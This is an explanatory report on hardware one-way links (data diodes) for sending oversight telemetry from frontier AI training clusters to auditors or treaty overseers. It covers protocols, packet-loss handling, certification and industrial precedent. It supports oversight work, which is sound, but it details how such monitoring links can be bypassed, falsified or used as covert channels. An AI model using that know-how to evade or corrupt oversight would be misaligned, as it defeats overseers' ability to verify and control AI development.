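# Hardware one-way links for exporting oversight data from frontier AI training clusters

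## What is a hardware one-way link, and why consider one for AI oversight?

A hardware one-way link is a network connection whose physical parts can carry data in one direction only. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such links to bring files into classified networks, and nuclear power plants use them to send readings out of systems that outsiders should not be able to tamper with. AI datacenters raise a similar problem. Auditors, regulators and treaty partners may want evidence of what happens inside them, but an attacker can normally use the connection that exports this evidence to get into the datacenter's systems.

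The datacenters that matter most here hold frontier training clusters. A training cluster is a large set of specialized chips wired together to work on one job, and a frontier cluster is one big enough to train the most capable AI models of its day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) focuses on computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Some newer designs allow for sites of 100,000 chips or more. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it, so they are what a thief most wants.

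The operator is the company or government that runs the cluster. The overseer is whoever checks the operator, whether an auditor, a regulator, or another state under a treaty. (Verification papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier".) Baker and colleagues split the overseer's job into two tasks: confirming that the operator's declared uses of its chips were accurate and within the rules, and confirming that there were no undeclared uses. Occasional visits are poorly suited to the second task, since the chips can be doing something else the day after the inspectors leave. An overseer would therefore want oversight telemetry, meaning logs, compute-use records, sensor readings and alerts that arrive while the cluster runs.

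The operator's security staff want as few connections as possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts rules for AI facilities that could plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers, described as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The rules prohibit all connections between the protected network and outside networks. Read literally, that includes a feed to an auditor as well as a connection to the internet.

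The overseer may also be a security risk. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the operator and overseer are rival states and the overseer would steal weights, code and training data if it could. A domestic regulator would not try to steal them, but its network is probably easier to break into than the cluster's, and an intruder would gain whatever access the regulator had.

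### Firewalls and data diodes

Most organizations guard a connection with a firewall, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a gateway that limits access between networks according to a security policy. The policy is a set of software rules about which programs may connect to which addresses. The cable can still carry data in both directions. Even a rule that permits only connections started from inside has to let replies in, because most network software waits for the receiver to confirm that the data arrived.

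A firewall's protection is only as good as the software that applies its rules. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) point out that an attacker who finds a flaw in a firewall could take it over and change its rules. They worry mostly about zero-days, flaws that attackers can exploit before anyone has issued a fix. Attackers save these flaws for valuable targets, and AI is speeding up the discovery of new ones.

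A data diode does without the rules. In the usual design, a light transmitter on one side shines down an optical fiber to a light receiver on the other, and the receiving side has no working transmitter facing back. An attacker who controls every computer at the receiving end still has nothing to send with. (The hardware can be humble. In the diode that Story and den Besten built from ordinary network parts, the receiving unit did come with a transmitter, and they put electrical tape over it.)

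NIST's glossary entry *Data Diode* gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name for the same device, while its separate entry *unidirectional gateway* describes a combination of hardware that cannot send anything back and software that copies databases and imitates servers so that ordinary applications can use the link. It is better to call the device alone a data diode, and the device with its software a unidirectional gateway, because only the device guarantees that nothing can be sent back. A bug in the software cannot add the transmitter that a return path would need.

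Someone with access to the room can defeat the link's physical guarantee by swapping the device or laying a second cable beside it. Cankaya therefore treats guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring as prerequisites for his whole system.

The alternative to a one-way link is an air gap, in which the protected network has no outside connection. But people still have to exchange data with most computers, and across an air gap they do it by hand. Story and den Besten call moving data on USB drives cumbersome and insecure. For oversight, someone would have to carry logs out of the building regularly, which rules out prompt alerts. A drive that goes back inside for the next batch is also an inbound path, a route by which data or commands from outside can reach the protected network.

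### Letting data in, or letting data out

A diode's guarantee depends on which way it faces. Story and den Besten explain this with two standard models from computer security. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, which deals with secrecy, a system's secrets are safe if information cannot leave it, even after an attacker has taken it over. Under the Biba model, which deals with integrity, or freedom from tampering, less trustworthy systems cannot corrupt a trustworthy one if it cannot receive anything from them.

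A diode that faces inward protects secrets by letting analysts on a classified network receive files from a less secret one while preventing anything from travelling back. New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB, describes diodes in its security manual as protection for the more highly classified system. Malicious files can still enter through such a link and do damage, but they cannot send data out through it.

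A diode that only lets data out protects a system from interference. For example, a dam's control system can use one to publish how much water is coming for people who live downstream, without giving anyone on the internet a route to the floodgates. MITRE's *Directional Network Link*, an entry in a catalog of cyber defenses, describes a similar setup for industrial plants, where staff elsewhere can view information from the safety systems but cannot modify those systems. This suits dams and plants because their owners usually care much more about keeping control of their equipment than about keeping the readings secret.

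AI oversight needs a one-way link that sends data out of the training cluster, because the evidence is produced inside and has to reach an overseer outside. Attaching such a link is awkward because the cluster also needs secrecy. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, lists theft of valuable intellectual property and sabotage among the risks of leaving these sites as they are. Besides finished weights, a cluster holds checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists weights, checkpoints and training runs as assets that existing security standards do not define as critical data.

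An outward-facing diode gives such a cluster the integrity guarantee but does nothing for secrecy. Getting both guarantees from direction alone would require blocking traffic both ways, which is an air gap. Any link that carries telemetry out therefore reduces secrecy in principle, and the open questions are by how much and how much of the loss other controls can recover.

### No inbound path, no unwanted outflow, truthful data

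People who call a monitoring link "secure" may have any of three properties in mind, and a diode supplies only one of them.

**No inbound path** means that nobody outside can use the link to reach the cluster. An outward-facing diode provides this only for its own link. The cluster will still have other ways in, through staff, replacement hardware, software and training data. Even for their air-gapped network, Thiergart and colleagues expect data to arrive from outside, and require screening for hostile content before anyone uses it. After installing a diode, an operator can fairly say only that oversight has added no new way in. This answers the objection security staff are likely to raise first, and is close to Cankaya's standard that a verification system should not lower the security of the site it monitors.

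**No unwanted outflow** means that nothing leaves except what the two sides have agreed to. A bare diode does not ensure this, because it passes whatever the sending side puts on the fiber, whether temperature readings or model weights. Without a return path, an outside thief can't send instructions through the link, but an insider, or malicious software that arrived in a supplier's component, can still send data out unprompted.

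The operator and the overseer also worry about different kinds of outflow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) turns both worries into design requirements. The operator must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, since it could smuggle out the results of undeclared work that way. The overseer must not be able to extract the operator's proprietary information through the monitoring device. A control that satisfies one party may do nothing for the other. For instance, Thiergart and colleagues want a rate cap, a hardware limit on how many bits per second may leave the part of the network that holds the weights. A low enough cap makes stealing a very large file impractically slow, but it would still let a short secret through.

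**Truthful data** accurately describes what happened. A diode can't ensure this, because the operator owns the machines on the sending side and a false power reading crosses the diode just as a true one does. The diode may even make checking slightly harder, because an overseer who finds a reading odd can't use the same link to ask for another. Evidence that the data is true has to come from measures that don't depend on the link's direction. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes that operators combine attestations, which are signed statements by hardware about what it is and what software it runs, with tamper-evident cameras and logged access controls, and then show the resulting proofs to third parties.

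Keeping intruders out and delivering truthful data are separate properties. An ordinary two-way connection to well-guarded sensors could deliver truthful data while still giving intruders a way in. A diode blocks that route, but if it carries whatever logs the operator chooses to write, the exported data proves very little.

### Has anyone built one for this purpose?

Searches of the web and research preprints found no AI company, regulator or treaty body that uses a one-way link to export oversight data from an AI cluster. The searches did not cover news archives, and operators of secure facilities have good reason not to disclose their cabling, so a private installation could well exist.

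Published proposals approach the idea from two directions, one of which is security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends data diodes for purpose-built sites that run already trained models, and argues that developers could build such sites today with proven technologies. RAND's summary presents the diodes as a way to protect weights, algorithms and the data that pass through the models, and does not mention an outside overseer. The recommendation is decent evidence that security engineers consider diodes suitable for an AI datacenter, but it doesn't show whether they would accept one that sends data to a regulator.

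Work on verification describes many overseers, but the diode is a minor component where it appears at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that states might jointly monitor network traffic in and out of datacenters, partly to reduce the risk of weights being moved improperly, but does not pursue this in its discussion of perimeter monitoring. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps (devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable), analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Taps and sensors would produce data that an outward link could carry. Baker and colleagues also warn that many of the technologies they cover have yet to be built or stress-tested.

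The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose comes closer. It would sit where a datacenter's traffic meets the outside world and compute hash commitments, which are short fingerprints of the data. The overseer would receive only these fingerprints, which don't reveal the data but let the overseer demand a check later that the data haven't been changed. A passive splitter, an unpowered optical part that divides a beam of light in two, would give the operator an identical copy of the stream, so the operator could confirm that it contained nothing else. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, would help keep the operator from interfering with the overseer's copy. The gateway is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

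Cankaya's system overview, a working draft, is the nearest published match, but it uses a diode mainly on the link into the operator's facility. Once the overseer holds the fingerprints, it can issue a challenge, an unpredictable request that the operator must answer with evidence. The challenges travel into a sealed auditing environment inside the facility, and a diode on that link stops any data from leaving through it. This is the old military use of a diode, to let data in without letting secrets out. For the link that carries fingerprints and audit results out to the overseer, Cankaya relies mainly on splitters and on equipment that receives and re-sends the signal to strip out anything hidden in it. He adds that data diodes "can help" to enforce the direction.

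## How can a link work when the receiver can never reply?

Most network software waits for the receiver to confirm what has arrived and resends the rest. A data diode blocks these confirmations, so the software stops working. Scott (2015) claims in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* that no modern communication protocol can pass through a bare diode. Sending telemetry out of a cluster over a one-way link therefore requires extra software on both sides and a way to handle lost data.

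### One log record, step by step

Suppose a server in the cluster records that a row of racks drew 900 kilowatts at noon and needs to send the overseer a copy. It would normally use TCP, the protocol that carries most web and file traffic. TCP begins with a three-way handshake, in which the sender asks to connect, the receiver agrees, and the sender confirms that the agreement arrived. The sender then numbers its data and waits for acknowledgements. Across a diode, the handshake fails at the second step because the receiver's reply can't get back, so the server never sends the record.

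Vendors get around this by putting a proxy, a computer that stands in for another one, on each side of the diode. Chan and Zhou (2021), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, describe the arrangement for the control systems of power grids. In an AI cluster the same arrangement would work like this:

1. The logging server opens a TCP connection to the sending proxy, which sits inside the protected network in place of the overseer's server. The proxy completes the handshake and acknowledges the record.
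2. The sending proxy strips off the TCP wrapping and repacks the record into numbered packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It adds error-correction data and, in some products, encryption.
3. The transmitter turns the packets into pulses of light.
4. The receiver on the far side turns the pulses back into electrical signals.
5. The receiving proxy checks the packets and reassembles the record. It then opens a separate TCP connection to the overseer's store, this time in place of the logging server.
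6. The store saves the record and acknowledges it. The acknowledgement reaches the receiving proxy and stops there.

The logging server and the store each complete a normal TCP exchange with a proxy rather than with each other. An acknowledgement to the logging server therefore means only that the sending proxy has the record. If someone unplugged the fiber, the server would still count deliveries as successful.

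Even the step in the middle needs workarounds, because network hardware is also designed for two-way traffic. Story and den Besten found that their equipment would not send anything until light reached the sender's own receiving port, so they used a splitter to send part of the transmitter's light back to that port. For some programs, they also had to enter the receiver's hardware address by hand, since a computer normally finds an address by sending a request and getting a reply.

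The parts for their diode cost about $70. Scott put the price of an industrial unidirectional gateway at over $100,000 and wrote that the proxy software provides most of the product's functionality.

### Losing packets without asking for them again

Some packets will not arrive. The sender on a two-way link can resend them, but a one-way sender cannot detect losses, so it has to send enough extra data in advance to cover any that occur.

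The crudest way to handle lost packets is to send everything two or more times. Forward error correction requires less extra data. The sender computes repair packets from the original ones, and the receiver uses them to rebuild whichever packets went missing.

For example, suppose a link loses 1% of packets, each independently of the others, and the sender groups its data into blocks of 10. All 10 packets arrive with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so about 9.6% of blocks arrive incomplete. Now suppose the sender adds two repair packets to each block, and any 10 of the 12 are enough to rebuild it. A block fails only if at least three of the 12 go missing, which happens about 0.02% of the time. An extra 20% of traffic has cut the failures by a factor of more than 400. (Sending every packet twice would double the traffic and still leave about 0.1% of blocks incomplete.)

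Packet losses are not always independent. A burst of interference or a brief outage can destroy neighboring packets together, and a block of 12 can't be recovered if all 12 are lost. Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data through their own diode and found that losses were rare but came in clusters, sometimes of 80 packets or more. On their Linux computers, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the fiber and reached the receiving computer, which discarded them because its program was too slow to empty a memory buffer.

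Story and den Besten's trials of lidi, an open-source program for diodes, show how much the clustering matters. With 2% repair data, only 79 of 10,000 transfers lost any packets to a full buffer, but 71 of those 79 failed. With 50% repair data, 93 transfers lost packets and all of them recovered. The table gives some of their other results on Linux. Each row covers 10,000 attempts to send one gigabit, and pydiode is their own program.

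| Program | Protection against loss | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | none | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | none | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 25% repair data, speed limit of 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% repair data | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | each packet sent once | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | each packet sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

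Completing 10,000 transfers without a failure is good evidence that failures are rare, but it can't rule out one every several thousand transfers. The results also come from two small desktop computers on a bench. Still, they suggest that a one-way link can be very reliable if its builders test the receiving software and space the repeated data far enough from the original that one burst doesn't destroy both.

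Sending data more slowly does not always make transfers more reliable. *All Data Diodes Are Not Equal* (Menoher, 2013), a white paper from the diode maker Owl Computing Technologies, recommends pacing the data so that the receiver can always keep up. In Story and den Besten's tests, this generally helped when the receiving program used one thread (line of execution) to read from the network and another to save the data. But when one thread did both jobs, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed and only 32.62% at 500 megabits per second.

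Some data will still be lost, and the receiver should at least know when that happens. It can detect most losses from sequence numbers. If packets 41 and 43 arrive but 42 doesn't, then 42 is missing. The sender can also finish with a digest, a short fingerprint of everything it sent, which the receiver compares with a digest of what it received. Both methods reveal a loss only when something later arrives. If the link fails after packet 43, the overseer sees a complete record up to 43 and then nothing, just as if there were nothing more to report.

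The sender usually transmits a heartbeat, a short message sent on a fixed schedule even when there is no other data to send. If heartbeats are due every 10 seconds and a minute passes without one, something has failed. Receiving software also needs a time limit so that it doesn't wait indefinitely. In one of Story and den Besten's trials, UDPcast's receiving program was still running hours after the transfer had ended, apparently because it had missed the opening packet.

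Repair data can't cover an hour-long outage. Such outages do happen, and Story and den Besten ran into system crashes after 35, 48 and 71 hours when they sent data continuously from Mac minis. The sender therefore needs a local buffer, a stored copy of recent records that it can send again. Since the sender can't detect the outage itself, it has to keep the copy for as long as the overseer might take to notice the gap and ask for the missing records by telephone or letter. Chan and Zhou also expect people to carry any feedback to a system behind a diode.

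Reliability matters more for oversight than for most industrial uses. A power company that loses a minute of readings loses only that data, but an overseer must also consider whether the operator withheld it on purpose, and the link itself can't show which happened. The more often accidental gaps occur, the easier it is for the operator to pass off a deliberate one as a fault.

### Letting a few replies back

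Another approach is to allow acknowledgements but control them tightly. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed this for sending data from a less secret network to a more secret one. Such a transfer is unreliable without acknowledgements, but acknowledgements can make it insecure, because the more secret network controls when each one is sent, and the timing can carry information even if the message is always the same. This is a covert channel, an unintended way of passing information through a permitted link. Kang and Moskowitz calculated that, without countermeasures, it could carry at most about one bit in the shortest time an acknowledgement takes, or about 1,000 bits per second if that time is a millisecond.

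The Pump is a box between the two networks that stores each message in its own buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself. It passes the message on separately and waits for the secret network to confirm it. The Pump delays each acknowledgement by a random amount based on a moving average of the secret network's recent response times, because a fast sender would overfill the buffer if acknowledgements were immediate. The sender therefore slows down when the receiver is slow, but the timing of any one acknowledgement carries much less information.

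In *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997) turned the idea into a network device, the Pump. Its buffer keeps messages through a power failure, and proxies called wrappers translate between the Pump and ordinary applications. The secrecy guarantee depends on the Pump alone, so a faulty wrapper can't break it. *The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, reports that the Naval Research Laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004 and that the Navy accredited it.

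The Pump gains reliability but gives up the physical guarantee. Its users have to trust software and a statistical argument about timing, whereas diode users can rely on the hardware having no transmitter to send data back. *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems*, a set of conference slides, lists the drawback of a one-way fiber as "no reliability" and that of the Pump as "very hard to analyze". The Pump also suits only applications that need very little information back. Chan and Zhou call it highly uncertain whether a diode with a reverse channel keeps its advantages over a firewall.

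The trade looks even worse for AI oversight, because the acknowledgements would run from the overseer's side into the cluster. While the Navy worried that secrets might leak out through the replies, the operator's concern would be that they provide a very narrow path in. Nobody could load a large program through it quickly, but a few bits would be enough to trigger malicious software already inside. The Pump would also be a computer that outsiders could reach, and any bugs in its software would be exposed to them. Logs rarely need an immediate answer, so repair packets and a generous local buffer seem a better choice.

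### A link that election observers could inspect

Jones and Bowersox (2006), in *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, rejected pumps for a similar reason. They were designing a link to carry results out of vote-tallying computers, and they wanted no return channel, not even for a single bit. In their example, one bit could convey the message "nobody is watching so it is safe to cheat now", which an AI overseer should worry about too.

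Their problem resembles AI oversight in other ways too. The election office has to publish data from a system that outsiders must not be able to enter, and the people checking the results may not trust the office. Recordable CDs would avoid the risks of a reusable drive, but Jones and Bowersox thought they were just cumbersome enough that many election offices would cheat. So they set out to build a link that an observer with only the most basic knowledge of electronics could inspect.

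Jones and Bowersox could not use most modern connections. USB and Ethernet need two-way exchanges at a low level even to send data one way. Fiber-optic devices were unsuitable because it is hard to tell which way the data flows without taking the device apart. Jones and Bowersox chose the RS-232 serial port, an old and simple connection, and built a diode for it with fewer than 20 components and no integrated circuits. A pair of red LEDs shines at light sensors across a small gap. The circuit fits in a mint tin, and an observer can take the board out and compare it with a diagram. The two halves can also go on opposite sides of the window between the counting room and the public area.

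The design's one compromise is that its light sensors come in the same packaging as LEDs. The preferred sensors, which look nothing like a light source, proved far too slow. An observer therefore has to understand a little of the circuit to know which end sends and which receives.

They applied the same principle to the data. The link sends the results repeatedly as plain text, one record per line, so a record lost in one round arrives in the next. Each line ends with a checksum, a number that reveals transmission errors. The sender computes it by taking each character in turn, multiplying the running total by five, adding the character's numerical code, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 65,536. They wrote that a more standard method would be too complex to explain to a typical undergraduate. The checksum catches accidental errors but not forgery, since anyone can compute it. Observers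 could add a second receiver to read the LEDs directly; newer designs use passive splitters for this. Because the sending side can't detect whether anything arrives, officials should declare the link operational only after someone has seen data on the public side.

Some of this would transfer poorly to a training cluster. Election results are small and final, so a computer can repeat all of them indefinitely, but a cluster's logs keep growing. The results are also public, while an operator would want to encrypt telemetry, and people can't read encrypted records at a glance.

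The serial link's biggest drawback is its low speed. It ran reliably at 9,600 bits per second under indoor lighting, about a million times slower than the fastest diodes below. Menoher also objects that a serial diode made by altering a cable depends on that cable, which someone can swap by accident or on purpose. He prefers special-purpose hardware at both ends of the link, inside locked equipment. His employer sold such hardware, but he is right about the cable, and his objection applies equally to a fiber diode made from ordinary parts.

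Chan and Zhou report that most diodes nevertheless use optical parts to guarantee physical isolation, whatever kind of network they connect. Jones and Bowersox would probably not have disputed that light can provide this isolation, since their own device used it to send data. They objected that an onlooker can't see which end of a fiber device emits the light. That is still true of current products, which are often sealed modules the size of a finger. Buyers of these modules rely on a laboratory to have inspected the inside.

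### What a certificate covers

The laboratories mostly work to the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker writes a "security target" that lists what the product should do and under what conditions. Evaluators check those claims at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. They examine the claims more rigorously at higher levels, but a higher level doesn't mean that the maker claims more for the product.

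Diodes can reach the top level of this scale, EAL7. In February 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI (2026), recertified a 10-gigabit diode from the Danish company Arbit at that level, with an added requirement about fixing flaws. The laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik tried to break the one-way guarantee in penetration tests and judged the diode resistant to attackers with high attack potential in its intended environment. The certificate is valid until February 2031. Gedrojc (2010) had already written a security target at EAL7+ for a diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT.

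According to the public security target, Arbit (2025), the module's input port has a light receiver and no means of emitting light. The device contains no software, firmware or settings to misconfigure, which helps by leaving little to examine. Its single security claim is that nothing entering at the output can leave through the input. With the input facing the cluster, this is the "no inbound path" property that an operator would want. Arbit lists exporting logs from a nuclear plant as one use.

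The certificate covers almost nothing else in the link. The evaluation excludes the communication software on either side. According to the security target, the one-way policy also doesn't guarantee delivery, so a diode that passed no data would still satisfy it. Owl Cyber Defense's *Common Criteria Evaluation Assurance Level and Data Diodes* argues that the levels may not apply to diodes in some cases. Owl is a vendor with reason to play down a competitor's certificates, but a buyer still shouldn't read EAL7 as a grade for the whole system.

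OPSWAT (2024) submitted gateway software for its NetWall Optical Diode that runs on a pair of Linux appliances, so the evaluation covered more of the working system but also much more that could go wrong. OPSWAT advertises EAL4+ certification for its unidirectional gateway, which is a lower rating than Arbit's, but the two ratings apply to different kinds of product.

A certificate may also carry less weight abroad. Under the international agreement on recognizing Common Criteria certificates, other countries accept Arbit's only up to EAL2, plus the requirement on fixing flaws, while the European agreement covers levels up to EAL4. A German regulator could reasonably rely on the BSI's work, but a rival state checking a treaty would probably want its own engineers to take a few modules apart.

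Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Arbit (2026) lists 10 gigabits per second over a single fiber in its August brochure, and Fox-IT advertises 1 to 10. These are the makers' figures for the connection, and repair data and cautious settings will lower the usable rate. The fastest setup that Story and den Besten ran without failures delivered about 620 megabits per second on a one-gigabit link. OPSWAT promises delivery with no data loss, but Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors publish no data on reliability. An overseer who needs complete logs would have to test a product before relying on it.

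### What an attacker could still go after

In 2015, Scott knew of no reported case of anyone bypassing a diode to get two-way traffic. This is only weak evidence, because diodes were uncommon then and many of their owners were governments that would not have announced a failure. The physical argument is much stronger, but it covers only the module and its fiber, and an attacker would do better to attack what surrounds them.

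**The proxies** are ordinary computers. Scott warns that most commercial gateways run on Linux servers, which become a weakness if nobody keeps them up to date. An intruder who controls the receiving proxy can delete or alter records before the overseer sees them, but still can't reach the cluster. Control of the sending proxy is worse because it lets an intruder falsify records at the source or hide other data among them. A hostile operator could also send data designed to exploit a bug in the receiving proxy, so the overseer should treat everything that comes off the link as untrusted.

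**Installation** mistakes can void the one-way guarantee even without an attack. The BSI's certificate holds only if a trained installer fits the module, the power supply stays within 5% of 3.3 volts, and nobody unauthorized can touch the device or interfere with it electrically, optically or by radiation. Arbit delivers its modules sealed and in person, with two people watching, to prevent substitution in transit. The guarantee is easier to break with a homemade diode. If somebody removes the tape from Story and den Besten's receiver and plugs in one more fiber, the link may work in both directions while the telemetry keeps arriving as before.

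Adding a second cable is perhaps the easiest mistake to make. Story and den Besten ran an ordinary Ethernet cable between the two computers that their diode connected, so that one could control the other during tests. Both computers were also on the campus network. They had to configure the software to use the diode, and they watched the activity lights to confirm that it did. This setup was sensible in a laboratory, but in a datacenter the same cable would provide a complete inbound path even if the diode worked perfectly. An engineer might well add one temporarily for troubleshooting and forget to remove it.

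**Maintenance ports** can also let data back into the cluster. Gateways need software updates, and Scott notes that vendors often have to maintain the equipment themselves. OPSWAT's appliances include an administration web page and a settings database, neither of which was part of the evaluated software. The Pump has a workstation for its administrator. If the operator connects the management ports of both proxies to one office network, or lets the vendor log in to the sending proxy from outside, data can reach the cluster without passing through the diode. The operator's security staff would need to trace every cable attached to the sending proxy, including those that carry no telemetry.

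## What has industrial use of one-way links shown?

Industrial plants have shown that outsiders can get the readings they need without a connection that could carry commands to the controls. By 2021, every operating nuclear power reactor in the United States had committed to using one-way hardware for this. The number of attacks these links have prevented is much harder to find out. Only part of the plants' experience carries over to training clusters, because plants use the links mainly to protect machinery, while a cluster also has valuable secrets to protect.

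### Copying a plant's records to a replica

Suppose a manufacturer wants to monitor the temperature of its turbine at a power plant in another city. The plant's controllers store time-stamped readings in a database called a historian. The manufacturer could query the historian, but the historian would then have to accept requests from outside the plant, and an attacker who broke into it could move on to the controllers.

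The usual solution is to keep a second historian outside the control network. Software in the plant sends each new reading through a one-way link, and software on the other side writes it to this replica. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends this design. The replica sits in a buffer network between the control and office networks, and office computers query it through an authenticated web interface. Waterfall Security, which sells unidirectional gateways, describes a similar arrangement for nuclear plants.

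An attacker who takes over the replica can read or falsify the copies but can't use the link to reach the turbine. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, points out that separating monitoring from operation also keeps errors in monitoring data from spreading to the data that runs the plant, because nothing feeds back from monitoring to operation. This helps because monitoring data often gets less checking.

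A replica would also ease one drawback of one-way links for AI oversight, which is that an overseer couldn't send queries into the cluster. The overseer could instead run as many queries as it liked on a copy of the cluster's logs, and several overseers could share the copy without adding any connections. However, they could only query records that the operator had agreed to copy. Similarly, if a plant never exported a sensor's readings, the turbine maker has to telephone and ask someone to add them. An overseer would therefore benefit from agreeing on a broad list of records before anyone installs the link.

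### What the rulebooks ask for

US nuclear rules come closest to requiring a diode. A 2009 regulation requires the owner of every power reactor to protect the reactor's digital safety, security and emergency systems from cyberattack, under a plan approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Owners typically base these plans on the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or an alternative guide (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026). The NRC revised Guide 5.71 in February 2023 (Gavrilas, *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*).

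The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the public draft of that revision, gives an example with five nested security levels. Level 4, the innermost, holds the systems whose failure could endanger the plant. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. NRC staff prefer hardware enforcement of this rule.

These are recommendations, and an owner may satisfy the regulation another way. But a diode becomes hard to remove once it is part of an approved plan. The NRC's draft guide *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which covers a wider range of reactor designs, explains that owners need the agency's approval before making any change that weakens the plan.

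The rules for the North American electricity grid reward one-way links but don't require them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, and some of their requirements apply only to systems with "External Routable Connectivity". Alrich (2017) quotes the definition, which depends on whether someone outside can reach the system "via a bi-directional routable protocol connection". A system whose only outside link is one-way doesn't meet this definition, so its owner has fewer requirements to satisfy. When NERC (2022) proposed new wording to suit newer network designs, it kept the word "bi-directional".

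Rewards of this kind can lead to disputes over definitions. Alrich discusses older serial devices connected through a multiplexer, a machine that combines several signals on one line. Whether those devices count as externally connected depends on what the multiplexer does with the traffic. An AI rule that gave operators credit for having no two-way connection would raise similar questions.

Vendors say that one-way links bring large regulatory exemptions. Waterfall Security claims that NERC exempts gateway users from over 35% of its cybersecurity requirements, and that the NRC exempts them from 21 of 26 rules about network perimeters. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* repeats the second figure but limits it to "some NRC contexts". Some relief is plausible, because the NRC's 2022 draft lets an owner omit a particular control after documenting that the attack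 it guards against is impossible. A diode would help to show this for attacks over a network, but the exemption would not be automatic, since the owner would still have to do the analysis.

The other main standards are advisory. NIST's Special Publication 800-82, last revised in September 2023 (third revision), is a guide to securing industrial control systems. According to OPSWAT, it recommends unidirectional gateways for sending data from a more secure zone to a less secure one. OPSWAT sells such gateways, and it overstates the NRC's guide by saying that it "mandates" isolation, so it may overstate NIST's recommendation too. The NIST guide also influences reactors indirectly, because NRC staff adapted many of their recommended controls from it.

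IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, is more general. Under its model, as the NCSC explains it, owners group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the paths between them. A diode is one way to control a path. Waterfall cites the series in support of its products, arguing that its gateways limit the spread of malicious code. That would make the gateways an accepted option but not a required one.

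The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also issues recommendations on computer security, but each member state decides what to require of its plants. Herdes, White and colleagues report in *Defensive Computer Security Architectures for Facilities with Radioactive Materials* that many nuclear plants have built layered defenses, either because regulators required them or to follow international practice. Smaller sites that hold radioactive material usually have less money and staff for this. Some countries may be stricter. According to Waterfall, France's cybersecurity agency has many requirements for hardware-enforced one-way flow.

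### The argument over making diodes compulsory

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked the agency to go further in *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software) From High Safety to Lower Safety* (2021), which called for one-way hardware wherever a system of high safety importance exchanges data with a less important one. The committee argued that security software can only stop attacks that have been seen before. Such software also needs constant updates, which could disrupt a control system or introduce malicious code.

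The committee also worried about the timing of the NRC's cybersecurity review, which happens when a plant's owner applies for an operating license. By then the network may already be designed and ready to manufacture, and adding one-way hardware could mean amending the license, with added delay and cost.

A review team of NRC staff disagreed, finding that existing rules already covered the risk (Sampson, 2021, *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software) From High Safety*). All operating reactors had committed to one-way hardware between their protected networks and any external network, so a mandate would add little. A mandate might also force the NRC to grant exemptions later, because the hardware may not suit new reactors that are remotely operated or largely autonomous. As an incentive, the team instead recommended telling reviewers how they could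 narrow one part of their safety review for designs with one-way links.

Sampson's team was probably right that a mandate would have changed very little at the existing reactors. The committee's point about timing still seems strong, and it applies to AI clusters too. Leaving room for a one-way link while designing a cluster's network is much easier than finding every other path out of a network that engineers have been extending for years.

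### What the newest guidance recommends

The NCSC and its partners, including the US agencies CISA and the FBI, recommend outbound-only connections where possible, as a goal rather than a minimum requirement. In the simplest version, software rules and a protocol that needs no replies keep traffic one-way. The agencies suggest considering a hardware one-way link, or data diode, for sites that face a high threat or where an attack would have severe consequences. Their main argument for a diode is that nobody can turn it back into a two-way link by mistake, as can happen with a badly configured firewall.

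The guidance also recommends checking data against a fixed description of what it should look like wherever it crosses an important boundary, which a diode can't do.

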